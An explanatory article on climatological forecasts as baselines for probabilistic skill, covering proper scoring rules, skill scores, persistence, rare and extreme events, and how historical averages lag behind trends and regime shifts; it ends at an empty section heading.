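# Climatological historical distributions as a baseline for probabilistic forecasts, and their failure to track regime shifts

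## What a climatological forecast is and how skill is measured against it

A climatological forecast is based only on past outcomes. A forecaster estimates the chance of rain in a town on 10 June by counting how often it rained there on or near that date in earlier years, and issues that frequency as the probability regardless of the current weather. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Climatological forecast* contrasts this with forecasting from "the dynamical implications of the current conditions". Forecasters usually shorten the name to "climatology", and the term also applies outside weather. An epidemiologist issues a climatological forecast by using the distribution of past influenza seasons as the forecast for the next one, as does a bank that estimates tomorrow's possible loss directly from its recent losses.

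Climatology serves chiefly as a reference forecast, or baseline, a simple forecast whose score a more elaborate one has to beat. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a forecaster's ability because some things are easy to forecast. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. A forecaster has skill only to the extent that their forecasts improve on a baseline that requires no insight.

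Past frequencies are a guide to future ones only while the process that produces them stays the same. A regime shift is a lasting change in that process, whether sudden or gradual. A climatological forecast reflects the shift only as new outcomes enter the record. Whether a forecaster should depart from the historical distribution depends partly on how likely such a shift is and partly on how forecasts are scored.

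### Building the distribution

Suppose the noon temperatures at a station on a given date over the past ten years, sorted from lowest to highest, were 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 23, 25 and 29 °C. Each year has a weight of one tenth. Two of the ten values are above 24, so the climatological probability of a noon warmer than 24 °C is 0.2. The 90th percentile, defined as the lowest value with at least nine tenths of the sample at or below it, is 25 °C. The remaining decision is which past observations to include in the sample.

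*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) computes a full-scale climatology from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather, for 1990 to 2019. This gives 30 values, one per year, for each combination of place, day of the year and time of day, such as Bamako, Mali, on the 150th day at noon (Universal Time). The mean and standard deviation of these values are then smoothed along the calendar with a 31-day window that gives less weight to days further from the central date. Turning a mean and standard deviation into a probability still requires assuming a shape for the distribution, such as the bell curve. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) avoid that assumption in the probabilistic baseline of *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for weather models. They keep the 30 years, unsmoothed, as separate members of an ensemble, a set of values that together represent the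 distribution.

A wider window gives a steadier estimate but blurs the seasonal cycle. If every day in a 31-day window counted equally, 30 years would supply 930 values instead of 30, but neighbouring days resemble each other, so the gain is much smaller than it would be with 930 independent values. Rasp and colleagues use a 61-day window for their baseline of average values. They note that it removes sampling noise but reduces the seasonal amplitude, because the hottest week of the year is averaged with cooler weeks on both sides.

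The length of the record involves a similar bargain. With ten independent years, a frequency whose true value is 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.13, and with thirty years about 0.07. But the older years may come from a different climate. A 30-year record contains some drift, especially in temperature, and Rasp and colleagues leave it uncorrected. Pooling several places also enlarges the sample, and does harm when the places differ, since a valley and a mountain thrown together give a distribution too wide for either. (Pooling unlike places when computing the score does a different kind of harm: as Hamill and Juras (2006) warned, it can produce skill that is not there.)

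These choices affect the baseline so much that "better than climatology" means little without knowing which climatology was used. *WeatherBench* (2020), the forerunner of the benchmark just described, compared one average for the whole year with a separate average for each calendar week. For temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level, roughly 1.5 kilometres up, the typical error was 5.51 degrees with the year-round average and 3.50 degrees with the weekly averages. A model with an error of 4 degrees would therefore show skill against the first baseline but no skill against the second.

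### Scores for probabilities

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the oldest of the scores in common use. Weather services had argued about how to grade forecasts for half a century, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, saw the trouble in the incentives. A forecaster who faced an arbitrary grading system could either ignore it or play it, and playing it meant forecasting something other than what one thought would happen. Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and to square the errors. In its modern form the Brier score over n occasions is

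BS = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The climatological 0.2 for a noon above 24 °C costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the day turns out that warm and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for the non-event, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.

Squaring the error removes the incentive to misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p and announces f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on f, and the first is zero only when f = p, so announcing p gives the lowest expected score, which is the best one. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Absolute error is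 not proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent expects an absolute error of 0.42 from announcing 0.3 but only 0.30 from announcing zero, and so has a reason to misreport.

Temperature is a number and not a yes-or-no event, and for numbers the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results:

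CRPS = ∫ [F(y) − 1(y ≥ x)]² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than y, x is the outcome, and the second term is 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand: the average distance between the forecast's members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random. If the ten-year sample above is the forecast and the day reaches 24 °C, the first term is 4.8 degrees, the second is 2.42, and the CRPS is 2.38 degrees. For a forecast of a single value, the score reduces to the absolute error.

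Seasonal outlooks often use a few ordered categories, such as cold, normal and warm. The ranked probability score (RPS) is the CRPS for that case. With M categories,

RPS = [1/(M − 1)] Σ (Pₘ − Oₘ)²

where Pₘ is the forecast probability of category m or any lower one, and Oₘ is 1 if the outcome fell in that range and 0 otherwise. Forecasters usually draw the boundaries so that each category held a third of past outcomes, and climatology then gives 1/3 to each. If the season turns out warm, the cumulative forecast of 1/3 and 2/3 meets a cumulative outcome of 0 and 0, and the score is (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or 0.28. If it turns out normal the score is 0.11. An outlook of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 scores 0.145 in either event, much better than climatology in the warm season and somewhat worse in the normal one. The accumulation makes distance count, so that probability placed on "cold" costs more in a warm season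 than probability placed on "normal".

Some forecasts consist of a single quantile, for instance the temperature that the day should exceed only one time in ten. Their proper score is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y,

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The climatological 90th percentile in the example is 25. An outcome of 29 gives a loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and an outcome of 21 gives a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, although both miss by four degrees. Raising the forecast q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per degree if the outcome falls below q and reduces it by τ per degree if the outcome falls above. These effects balance on average when the outcome falls below q with probability τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the τ quantile they believe. Twice the quantile loss, averaged over all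 levels from 0 to 1, equals the CRPS. The behavior of these scores at extreme quantiles, which outcomes rarely pass, needs separate treatment.

Proper scores can still disagree about imperfect forecasts. In *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015) object to the CRPS using a two-humped forecast of strong wind from either the east or the west. The forecast gives almost no probability to calm conditions, yet it gets its best CRPS when there is no wind, because that outcome is at the forecast's median. They prefer the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability density at the outcome and becomes infinitely bad if that density is zero. Their objection is sound, but it depends on the forecast having little probability near its median. A climatological sample of daily temperature usually has one hump, so the two scores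 are less likely to conflict.

### Calibration and sharpness

Proper scores reward both calibration and sharpness. Forecasts are calibrated when events occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply, so that it rains on a fifth of the days given a 20 per cent chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, and it depends only on the forecasts. One can check the calibration of forecasts of a numerical quantity by noting the percentile at which each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts.

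Climatology is well calibrated almost by construction. If each category held a third of past seasons and the process has not changed, each will hold about a third of future ones, which is why *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) says the forecast of 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 should be calibrated. But this forecast is the same every time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliability, another name for calibration, is easy to achieve if the forecast does not have to be informative.

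Gneiting and colleagues measured the difference with a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer draws a current state from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees the state and issues the second curve. A climatological forecaster ignores the state and always issues a curve with mean 0 and variance 2, the sum of the two variances. Both are calibrated by the percentile check, and their 90 per cent intervals captured 90.0 per cent of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7 per cent for the climatological one. The ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. The CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for climatology, and since both were calibrated, the difference comes entirely from sharpness.

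The simulation keeps the long-run distribution fixed, an assumption that Gneiting and colleagues equate in meteorology with a stable climate. If that assumption fails, climatology is no longer calibrated. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) avoids this problem by taking the distribution from the observations of the verification period itself. This "sample climatology" is perfectly reliable by definition, even in a period unlike any before it, but nobody could have issued it as a forecast at the time. After a regime shift, the same forecaster can therefore show quite different skill against a baseline from earlier years than against one from the verification period, and papers do not always make clear which they used.

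### The skill score

A raw score of 2.38 degrees or 0.145 is hard to judge by itself. The skill score turns it into a fraction: the improvement that the forecast achieved over the baseline, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have achieved. If S is the forecast's average score and B the baseline's, the achieved improvement is B − S. A perfect forecast scores 0 on all the measures above, so the greatest possible improvement is B, and

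skill = (B − S)/B = 1 − S/B.

A value of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did exactly as well as the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. Negative values have no lower limit. When S and B are RPS values, the result is the ranked probability skill score, or RPSS.

In an example from Brier's paper, ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting the climatological probability of 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44, so the forecasts had a skill of 1 − 0.19/0.44 = 0.57. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42, for a skill of 0.05. A forecaster who could not tell one day from the next could therefore still beat the historical frequency by recognizing that the period as a whole would be wetter than usual, and Brier thought this deserved credit. A forecaster with no skill of any kind would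 do best to forecast climatology.

A forecaster who is sharp but wrong can easily have negative skill. For example, a model might issue the same ensemble of 22, 23, 24 and 25 °C on two days, with the ten-year temperature sample as the climatological forecast. On the first day the temperature reaches 24 °C, and the model's CRPS is 0.375 against 2.38 for climatology. On the second it reaches only 17 °C, and the model's CRPS is 5.875 against 1.78. The model's skill over the two days together is −0.50, because its CRPS is further above climatology's on the second day than it was below it on the first.

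A skill of 1 is not a sensible target either. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster had all the available information but reached a skill of only 1 − 0.56/0.78 = 0.28, because the remaining variation was chance. A low skill score may therefore reflect a poor forecaster or an unpredictable process, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. CAWCR cautions that the score is also unstable in small samples, and rarer events require more cases for a stable value. If the analyst computes the baseline from the same outcomes used to test the forecast, the skill score is no longer strictly proper, though this problem shrinks as the sample grows.

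### Persistence and the choice of baseline

Persistence, an equally simple alternative to climatology, is the forecast that the latest observed value will continue. Which of the two is more accurate depends on the autocorrelation r, the correlation between values separated by the lead time. The lead time is the time from issuing a forecast to the moment it is for.

Suppose a quantity has a stable mean and variance s², and a forecast adds a fraction w of today's departure from the mean to the mean. The forecast's mean squared error is s²(1 − 2wr + w²), where r is the correlation between today's value and the value being forecast. Setting w = 0 gives climatology, with an error of s². Setting w = 1 gives persistence, with an error of 2s²(1 − r), which is below s² only when r exceeds 0.5. The error is smallest at w = r, where it equals s²(1 − r²). The forecast is then r times the latest value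 plus 1 − r times the mean, and its error is never larger than that of climatology or persistence.

| Autocorrelation r | Climatology | Persistence | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

*Mean squared error as a multiple of the variance s².*

Autocorrelation usually fades as the lead time grows, so persistence beats climatology at short lead times but does worse at longer ones. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, worked this out for an artificial atmosphere in which each step keeps 80 per cent of the previous departure from the mean and adds noise. Persistence became less accurate than climatology after 3.1 steps. Once the autocorrelation reaches zero, the squared error of persistence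 is twice that of climatology, a skill of −1, and its typical error is √2 times as large, or 41 per cent higher. ECMWF (2015), the European weather centre, points out that an elaborate weather model ends at the same error level if its swings are as large as the real ones but no longer correspond to them.

A forecast's measured skill therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argued that the most accurate naive method should be the reference. Murphy noted that most forecasters already agreed in principle, and that the meteorological literature had shown for some thirty years that combining climatology and persistence was better than using either alone, with little effect on practice. Using the combination as the reference would lower the published skill of many operational forecasts.

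The CAWCR guide lists ten daily temperature forecasts with the observed values, and assumes a climatological mean of 14 °C. If we treat the days as consecutive and drop the first, which has no previous day to supply a persistence forecast, the same nine forecasts have a squared-error skill of 0.77 against climatology, 0.74 against persistence and 0.61 against the best combination of the two. The weight in that combination was fitted to the same nine days, which makes the combined baseline a little too good.

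Solar and wind forecasters have taken the advice furthest. *Standard of reference*, a test of day-ahead solar forecasts at 32 sites, repeats Murphy's reasoning that using the strongest naive method as the reference guards against exaggerating skill. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, also tried the combination on wind speed. At their longest horizon, its normalised error was 42.1, compared with 58.5 for persistence. The ratio of 1.39 is close to the theoretical limit of √2. Long-range forecasters still measure skill against climatology, and a verification standard published by the Met Office names it as the reference for its skill score. Judging by the table, this does little harm because r is small at long lead times, which makes the best combination nearly the same as climatology, whereas climatology alone is easy to beat in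 a series where r stays high.

Persistence is harder to use when the forecast must be a whole distribution, because a single value has no spread. Forecasters can estimate the spread from recent errors. For two-hour forecasts at a wind farm in the American north-west, Gneiting and colleagues used the 19 most recent persistence errors to build a distribution around the latest wind speed, and the resulting 90 per cent intervals captured 89.2 per cent of outcomes.

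Much of this approach to measuring skill comes from Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, whose 1987 general framework combined graphical displays, summary measures and scoring rules. The approach's formulas for naive forecasts assume a stable process. *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (Voyant, Banes and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the mean, variance and autocorrelation change with the hour or season, provided that they repeat with each cycle. A regime shift violates even the relaxed assumption because it does not repeat. If the true mean moves by d while the forecaster keeps using the old one, climatology is off by d on average and the combination of climatology and persistence by (1 − r)d, while persistence alone has no such bias once the latest observation comes from the new regime.

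## Why past distributions are hard to beat in the tails and slow to follow a shift

The best combination of climatology and persistence gives today's departure from the mean a weight of r, the correlation between today's value and the later one, and r usually shrinks as the lead time grows. If the quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s², today's value is x, and later values depend on it linearly, the best forecast is a bell curve with mean rx and variance s²(1 − r²). At short lead times this curve is narrow and lies close to x. When r reaches zero, the forecast is the same as the climatological distribution.

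In *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes*, Benincasa, Du and colleagues (2026) treat the general case of several variables that influence one another. They start an ensemble from a single known state and let it evolve under random noise and a linear pull towards a mean of zero. The ensemble's average decays to zero, while its spread grows from zero to that of the long-run distribution. The argument assumes that the long-run distribution does not change during the forecast, which is reasonable for their example, a pattern of tropical cloud and wind with a cycle of 30 to 60 days.

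Skill falls faster than correlation as lead time grows. The expected CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast is its standard deviation divided by √π, so the best forecast's skill against climatology is 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the forecast mean and the outcome. A correlation of 0.5 gives a skill of 0.13. In the artificial atmosphere described earlier, where each step keeps 80 per cent of the previous departure, skill is 0.40 after one step, 0.14 after three, 0.06 after five and 0.006 after ten.

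In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured the lead time at which the CRPS of an ECMWF ensemble was no longer significantly better than that of climatology in the real atmosphere. This horizon was 16 to 23 days for momentary values at single grid points and considerably longer for averages over time or area. Edward Lorenz had estimated a limit of 16.8 days in 1969. The horizon depends on the forecasting system. *VistaCast* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that kept positive skill up to day 27 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, in a comparison where ECMWF's ensemble lost its skill between days 14 and 19 across five variables.

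Forecasts may still contain some information beyond the measured horizon. Buizza and Leutbecher cite an estimate, from a simplified model run with thousands of members, that forecast and climatological distributions in the middle latitudes become indistinguishable only after about 45 days. By then the difference is far too small to show in the scores of a year's forecasts. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) applies the same criterion in ecology, counting a variable as predictable for as long as its forecast distribution differs from the climatological one.

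The skill of many systems falls below zero, where in theory it should level off, and having a limited number of ensemble members can be enough to cause this. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) illustrates the effect with artificial forecasts that have lost all predictability. Their ensemble average still fluctuates randomly around the climatological mean because it comes from a finite number of members. If N members are independent draws from the climatological distribution, their expected skill against the exact distribution is −1/N, which is −0.02 for 50 members, −0.1 for ten, and −1 for a single forecast.

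Bias and excessive confidence lower the score further. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), a comparison of machine-learning ensembles, every system's skill had fallen towards zero by day 15, and one system's was −0.011. Developers now treat a clean return to climatology as a design goal. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the requirements for a model that forecasts up to 126 days ahead.

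### Rare events

Rare events make the contest harder at any lead time. Suppose a calibrated forecaster issues a probability p that varies from day to day around an average of b, the base rate. The expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which equals b(1 − b) − Var(p). Forecasting b every day scores b(1 − b). The forecaster's skill is therefore

skill = Var(p) / [b(1 − b)].

If an event occurs on 1 per cent of days (b = 0.01), and recognisable conditions raise its probability p to 10 per cent on one day in twenty, then p is about 0.53 per cent on the other days. A forecaster who knows these probabilities exactly can identify the twentieth of days on which half of all the events are expected to fall. The skill of these forecasts is the variance of p, 0.000426, divided by b(1 − b), 0.0099, which gives 0.043. For an event that happens half the time, a forecaster gets about the same skill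 just by telling days with a 40 per cent probability from days with a 60 per cent probability.

A skill that small leaves little room for error. If the forecaster correctly identifies the high-risk days but gives them a probability of 20 per cent instead of 10, the mistake adds 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005, to the average score. That is more than the whole gain of 0.000426, so the skill drops to about −0.007. Any forecast above 19 per cent on those days scores worse than ignoring the conditions.

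It also takes years to find out whether such a forecaster has skill. The daily difference between the two Brier scores is tiny on most days and large on the few days when the event occurs, so its average is noisy. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the expected gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,300 independent days, or nine years. (Scoring only the days on which the event happened would not help, since the best strategy would then be to forecast it every day.)

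A forecast with low Brier skill can still be useful. Suppose a precaution costs one twentieth of the damage that it fully prevents. It pays whenever the probability is above 5 per cent, so someone who relies on the base rate, which is lower than that, never takes it. Someone who takes it on the high-risk days prevents half the damage and cuts the total cost of damage and precautions by a quarter. The forecaster who announces 20 per cent has negative skill but leads people to the same decisions and so saves them the same amount. The Brier score averages over every threshold at which someone might act, and for a rare event most of those thresholds are far from the forecast probabilities.

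### Extreme quantiles

For quantiles, the difficulty takes another form. The expected quantile loss changes at the rate F(q) − τ as the forecast q rises, where F(q) is the true probability of an outcome no higher than q. At the true quantile this slope is zero, and it steepens at a rate given by f, the probability density there. An error of d in the quantile therefore adds about

f·d²/2

to the expected loss. In a thin tail f is small, so correcting an error of a given size lowers the loss very little. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, an error of 0.2s adds about 0.0080s to the loss at the median, 0.0021s at the 95th percentile and 0.0005s at the 99th. If an analyst averages the losses over many quantiles, as the CRPS does, improvements in the tail hardly register.

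Dividing by the baseline's loss at the same level removes this particular handicap. For a bell curve, the smallest achievable loss is also proportional to the density, and an error of 0.2s adds about 2 per cent to it at every level. Using current conditions can reduce the baseline's loss by at most a fraction 1 − √(1 − r²) at every level, as with the CRPS.

The tail is harder to forecast because the forecaster needs the right spread as well as the right centre. If the forecast distribution is 20 per cent too narrow, its median is unaffected, but its 95th percentile is off by a third of a standard deviation and its 99th by nearly half. The table applies this to a forecaster whose information has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome.

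| Quantile | Independent cases needed to detect an error of 0.2s | Skill with the right spread | Skill with a spread 20 per cent too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 600 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95th | 1,700 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 99th | 5,000 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

*Values for a bell curve with known parameters. An error counts as detected when its average cost is twice the standard error.*

An overconfident forecaster can have positive skill in the middle of the distribution and negative skill at both extremes. Climatology avoids this overconfidence, at least while the process is stable, because its spread comes from past outcomes. Errors in the tails also take many more cases to detect, since only one outcome in twenty lies above the 95th percentile and one in a hundred above the 99th. The forecaster might wait years for enough evidence to correct them.

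### The baseline's own errors

So far we have assumed that the climatological distribution is known exactly, but in practice it has to be estimated from past data. An empirical quantile from n independent values has a variance of about τ(1 − τ)/(n·f²), and substituting this for d² in the formula above gives the average loss in score. With 30 values from a normal distribution, the estimated median scores 2.6 per cent worse on average than the exact one, and the estimated 95th percentile about 7 per cent worse. A forecaster could therefore show some skill at the 95th percentile just by estimating the long-run distribution better, without looking at current conditions. Fitting a normal distribution to the 30 values cuts the loss at the 95th percentile to about 4 per cent, but only if the data are normally distributed, which rainfall and market losses usually are not.

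The empirical distribution gives no probability to values above the highest in the sample. But if the process is unchanged, the next independent value has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the highest so far. After 30 years that is 1 in 31, so about 3 per cent of outcomes exceed the highest value the baseline allows. The CRPS gives such outcomes a finite penalty, whereas the logarithmic score would give an infinite one, which is another reason Smith and colleagues distrust the CRPS.

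Sampling error also affects the baseline's overall score. An ensemble of thirty past years has an expected CRPS one thirtieth higher than that of the exact distribution. Measured against this baseline, a 50-member ensemble that has lost all predictive information still shows a skill of about +0.013, only because it is larger. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024) examines a related problem, which arises when forecasts and outcomes are both measured as departures from a climatology based on a few years. With five years of past forecasts, the ratio of an ensemble's spread to its error was about 12 per cent too high or too low, depending on whether the climatology included the year being forecast. With twenty years, the discrepancy was about 2.5 per cent.

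When a tail contains few observations, one way to estimate it is to add outcomes from a model. Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022) note in *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections* that a century of observations contains very few extreme multi-year droughts. Climate centres hold archives of old ensemble forecasts that are many times larger than the observed record. The ensemble members are effectively extra draws from the model's climatology at lead times long enough for the forecasts to have lost their skill. They help only if the model's extremes resemble real ones, which is hard to check because so few real extremes have been observed.

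### When the distribution moves

An empirical distribution also does not use the order of its data, so it cannot show a trend. In the ten-year temperature sample used earlier, two of the ten noons were above 24 °C. If those two were the most recent, or if the values had risen steadily from 14 to 29 °C, a forecaster would suspect that the station was warming, but the climatological probability of exceeding 24 °C would still be 0.2.

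If the mean rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes, about 26 per cent of outcomes exceed the old 95th percentile and 9 per cent exceed the old 99th. The expected CRPS of the old distribution rises from 0.56 to 0.84 standard deviations. A forecaster who knows the new mean but has no information about individual days still scores 0.56, a skill of 0.32 relative to the old distribution. To achieve the same skill in a stable climate, a forecaster would have to make perfect use of current conditions that had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome.

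Knowing the new mean helps most in the tail. Measured by quantile loss, the forecaster who knows it has a skill of 0.32 at the median, 0.45 at the 95th percentile and 0.53 at the 99th. After a shift, climatology therefore fails worst at the extreme quantiles, even though it is hard to beat there when the process is stable.

Risbey and colleagues demonstrated the two sources of skill with an artificial series loosely modelled on global temperature. They ran 150 forecasts of 20 years each, with 100 members per forecast, all starting close to the "observed" values. Without a trend, skill against climatology fell to about zero after five years, as the members spread out over the whole historical range. They then added warming of 0.02 °C a year to both the forecasts and the outcomes. Skill again fell over the first few years, but then rose as temperatures moved outside the historical range. By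 then the forecasts could not tell a warm year from a cool one, so their skill came entirely from knowing where the distribution had moved. The experiment overstates the skill a real forecaster would have, because the forecasts were given the exact trend.

A forecaster has to infer a shift from noisy outcomes. If yearly outcomes are independent and have standard deviation s, their average after k years in the new regime has a standard error of s/√k. A rise of one standard deviation therefore takes four years to move the average two standard errors above the old mean. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size, so a shift of half a standard deviation takes sixteen years.

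### How much of the past to keep

The obvious repair is to drop the older years. Suppose the true mean rises by b each year and the forecaster uses the average of the last n years to forecast the next one. The middle of the window lies (n − 1)/2 years before the latest observation, and the forecast is for one year after it, so the average is out of date by (n + 1)/2 years. It falls short of the true mean by

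lag = b(n + 1)/2.

A shorter window reduces the lag and increases the noise, because an average of n independent years has a variance of s²/n. Adding the squared lag gives the mean squared error of the estimated mean:

s²/n + b²(n + 1)²/4.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n²(n + 1) = 2s²/b², so the best window is close to (2s²/b²)^(1/3). For a year-to-year standard deviation of 0.5 °C and a trend of 0.025 °C a year, 2s²/b² is 800 and the best window is about 9 years. The mean estimated from a 9-year window trails the true mean by 0.125 °C. With a 30-year window, it trails by 0.39 °C, more than three quarters of a standard deviation.

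The exact window length matters less than the formula suggests, because most of the error in forecasting a single year comes from that year's own variation, which no window removes. When that variation is included, the mean squared error is about 4 per cent higher with a window of 5 or 15 years than with a window of 9, and 39 per cent higher with a window of 30.

Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, did the same calculation for climate records, allowing for correlation between successive years. For the example's trend of 0.05 standard deviations a year, the best window for estimating the mean in the latest year is 9.6 years if the noise is independent and 12.5 years if its year-to-year correlation is 0.5. With independent noise and a trend one fifth as strong, the best window is 27.5 years. The best window therefore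 differs between variables as well as places. KNMI, the Dutch weather service, advises in its *Atlas anomalies* that 10 or 20 years is often enough for temperature, whereas 50 years often gives the best results for precipitation, which varies more relative to its trend.

Ten years after a sudden shift raises the mean by one standard deviation, a 30-year window holds ten values from the new regime and twenty from the old. The climatological probability of exceeding the old 95th percentile has risen from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent, less than half of the true 26 per cent. The window catches up fully only when the last year from the old regime drops out. A short window catches up sooner, but its forecasts are noisier when the process is stable. The noise is worst in the tail, since the nine values in a nine-year window give little information about the 95th percentile.

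### Weights and trend lines

Under a steady trend, gradually reducing the weight of older years has no advantage for estimating the mean over a window that drops them all at once. If each year has a fraction (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the weight of the year after it (0.8 for a 9-year window), the weighted average has the same lag and noise as an n-year window. After a sudden jump, the weighted average responds faster at first, with 33 per cent of the error remaining after five years compared with 44 per cent for the 9-year window. After nine years, the window has caught up completely, while the weighted average still has 13 per cent of the error.

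Fitting a straight line and extending it removes the lag if the trend is linear, but it makes the forecast noisier because the forecaster has to estimate a slope as well as a level. For a forecast one year beyond n years of independent data, the variance of the estimated mean is s²(4n + 2)/[n(n − 1)]. With 30 years of data that is 0.14s², about four times the variance of a plain 30-year average. In the example above the line is still the better choice, with a typical error of 0.19 °C, against 0.21 °C for the best window and 0.40 °C for the 30-year average. If there is no trend, the line's typical error stays at 0.19 °C, while that of the 30-year average falls to 0.09 °C.

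In *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*, Proietti and Giovannelli (2025) show that a plain running average is the best estimate when the level is constant but needs a correction when there is a trend. They apply only part of the correction, choosing the share that minimises the expected squared error. A partial correction makes sense when the trend is uncertain, as it nearly always is at the end of a record.

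Livezey and colleagues reduced the noise by using the large-scale temperature trend as well as the local record. Large-scale temperatures showed little trend from about 1940 to the mid-1970s and rose roughly linearly afterwards, so the team fitted US temperature records with a "hinge", a flat line until 1975 joined to a sloping one. The years before 1975 constrain the level at which the slope starts. With independent noise, the hinge kept the standard error of the estimated mean below half a standard deviation for 14 years beyond the data, compared with 7 years for a straight line fitted to the last 30 years alone.

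They also recorded how trend lines go wrong. The winters of 1976–77 and 1977–78 were unusually warm in the western United States and brought record cold to the east, so trend lines that start then exaggerate the warming in the east and understate it in the west. In north-central Montana and in the Sierra Nevada and desert California, winter temperatures rose and then appeared to level off, and the hinge gave higher estimates for 2005 than a 10-year average did. The authors could not say whether the levelling was real or noise.

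Moving the centre of the distribution may also not be enough. A trend inside the window widens the historical distribution because the drift counts as variability, and the spread can change while the mean stays the same, as when a market turns volatile. For this reason, *Up-to-date probabilistic temperature climatologies* (2015), a study supported by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, compared moving averages, weighted averages and piecewise trend lines as full probability distributions, which show how the chances of hot and cold extremes are changing.

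Smith and colleagues tried a version that needs no trend line. Their "dynamic climatology" for global mean temperature takes the latest observed value and adds each past change over the same number of years as the forecast, so a five-year forecast uses every five-year change in the record. For forecasts started between 1960 and 2009, it consistently outscored the fixed distribution of past temperatures on three proper scores. A climate model also beat the fixed distribution easily, but its lead over the dynamic version was much smaller, with about 40 per cent more probability density on the outcome at most lead times. In an earlier study, a different climate model with fewer ensemble members had failed to beat the dynamic version. The changes came from the whole record, including years after the forecasts started, so a forecaster at the time could not have issued quite such a good baseline.

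Adding a trend helps most where the trend is large relative to the noise. The University of Helsinki's *A new paper on verification of probabilistic climate change forecasts* reports that, for temperature, forecasts that included human-caused warming did much better than a reference with natural variability alone. The improvement was much smaller for precipitation.

### Betting on a shift before it shows

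All of these repairs use outcomes that have already happened, or assume that a past trend will continue. Before a new shift has left any trace in the record, the forecaster can only assign it a probability. Suppose there is a chance p that the mean is about to rise by one standard deviation. The best forecast mixes the old distribution and the shifted one in the proportions 1 − p and p, and its expected advantage over climatology in CRPS is

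0.27·p²

in units of the standard deviation. Because p is squared, small probabilities bring almost no expected reward. At p = 0.5 the mixture improves the expected score by about 10 per cent, and at p = 0.1 by about half of one per cent.

When the forecaster puts the probability of a shift at p = 0.1, the mixture scores 0.5 per cent worse than climatology if the process stays stable and 6 per cent better if it shifts. At the 95th percentile, it scores 1.6 per cent worse without a shift and 18 per cent better with one. If the forecaster's probability is right, nine test periods in ten will contain no shift, and in each of those the mixture's expected score will be slightly worse than climatology's.

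## Seasonal temperature outlooks scored against an outdated average

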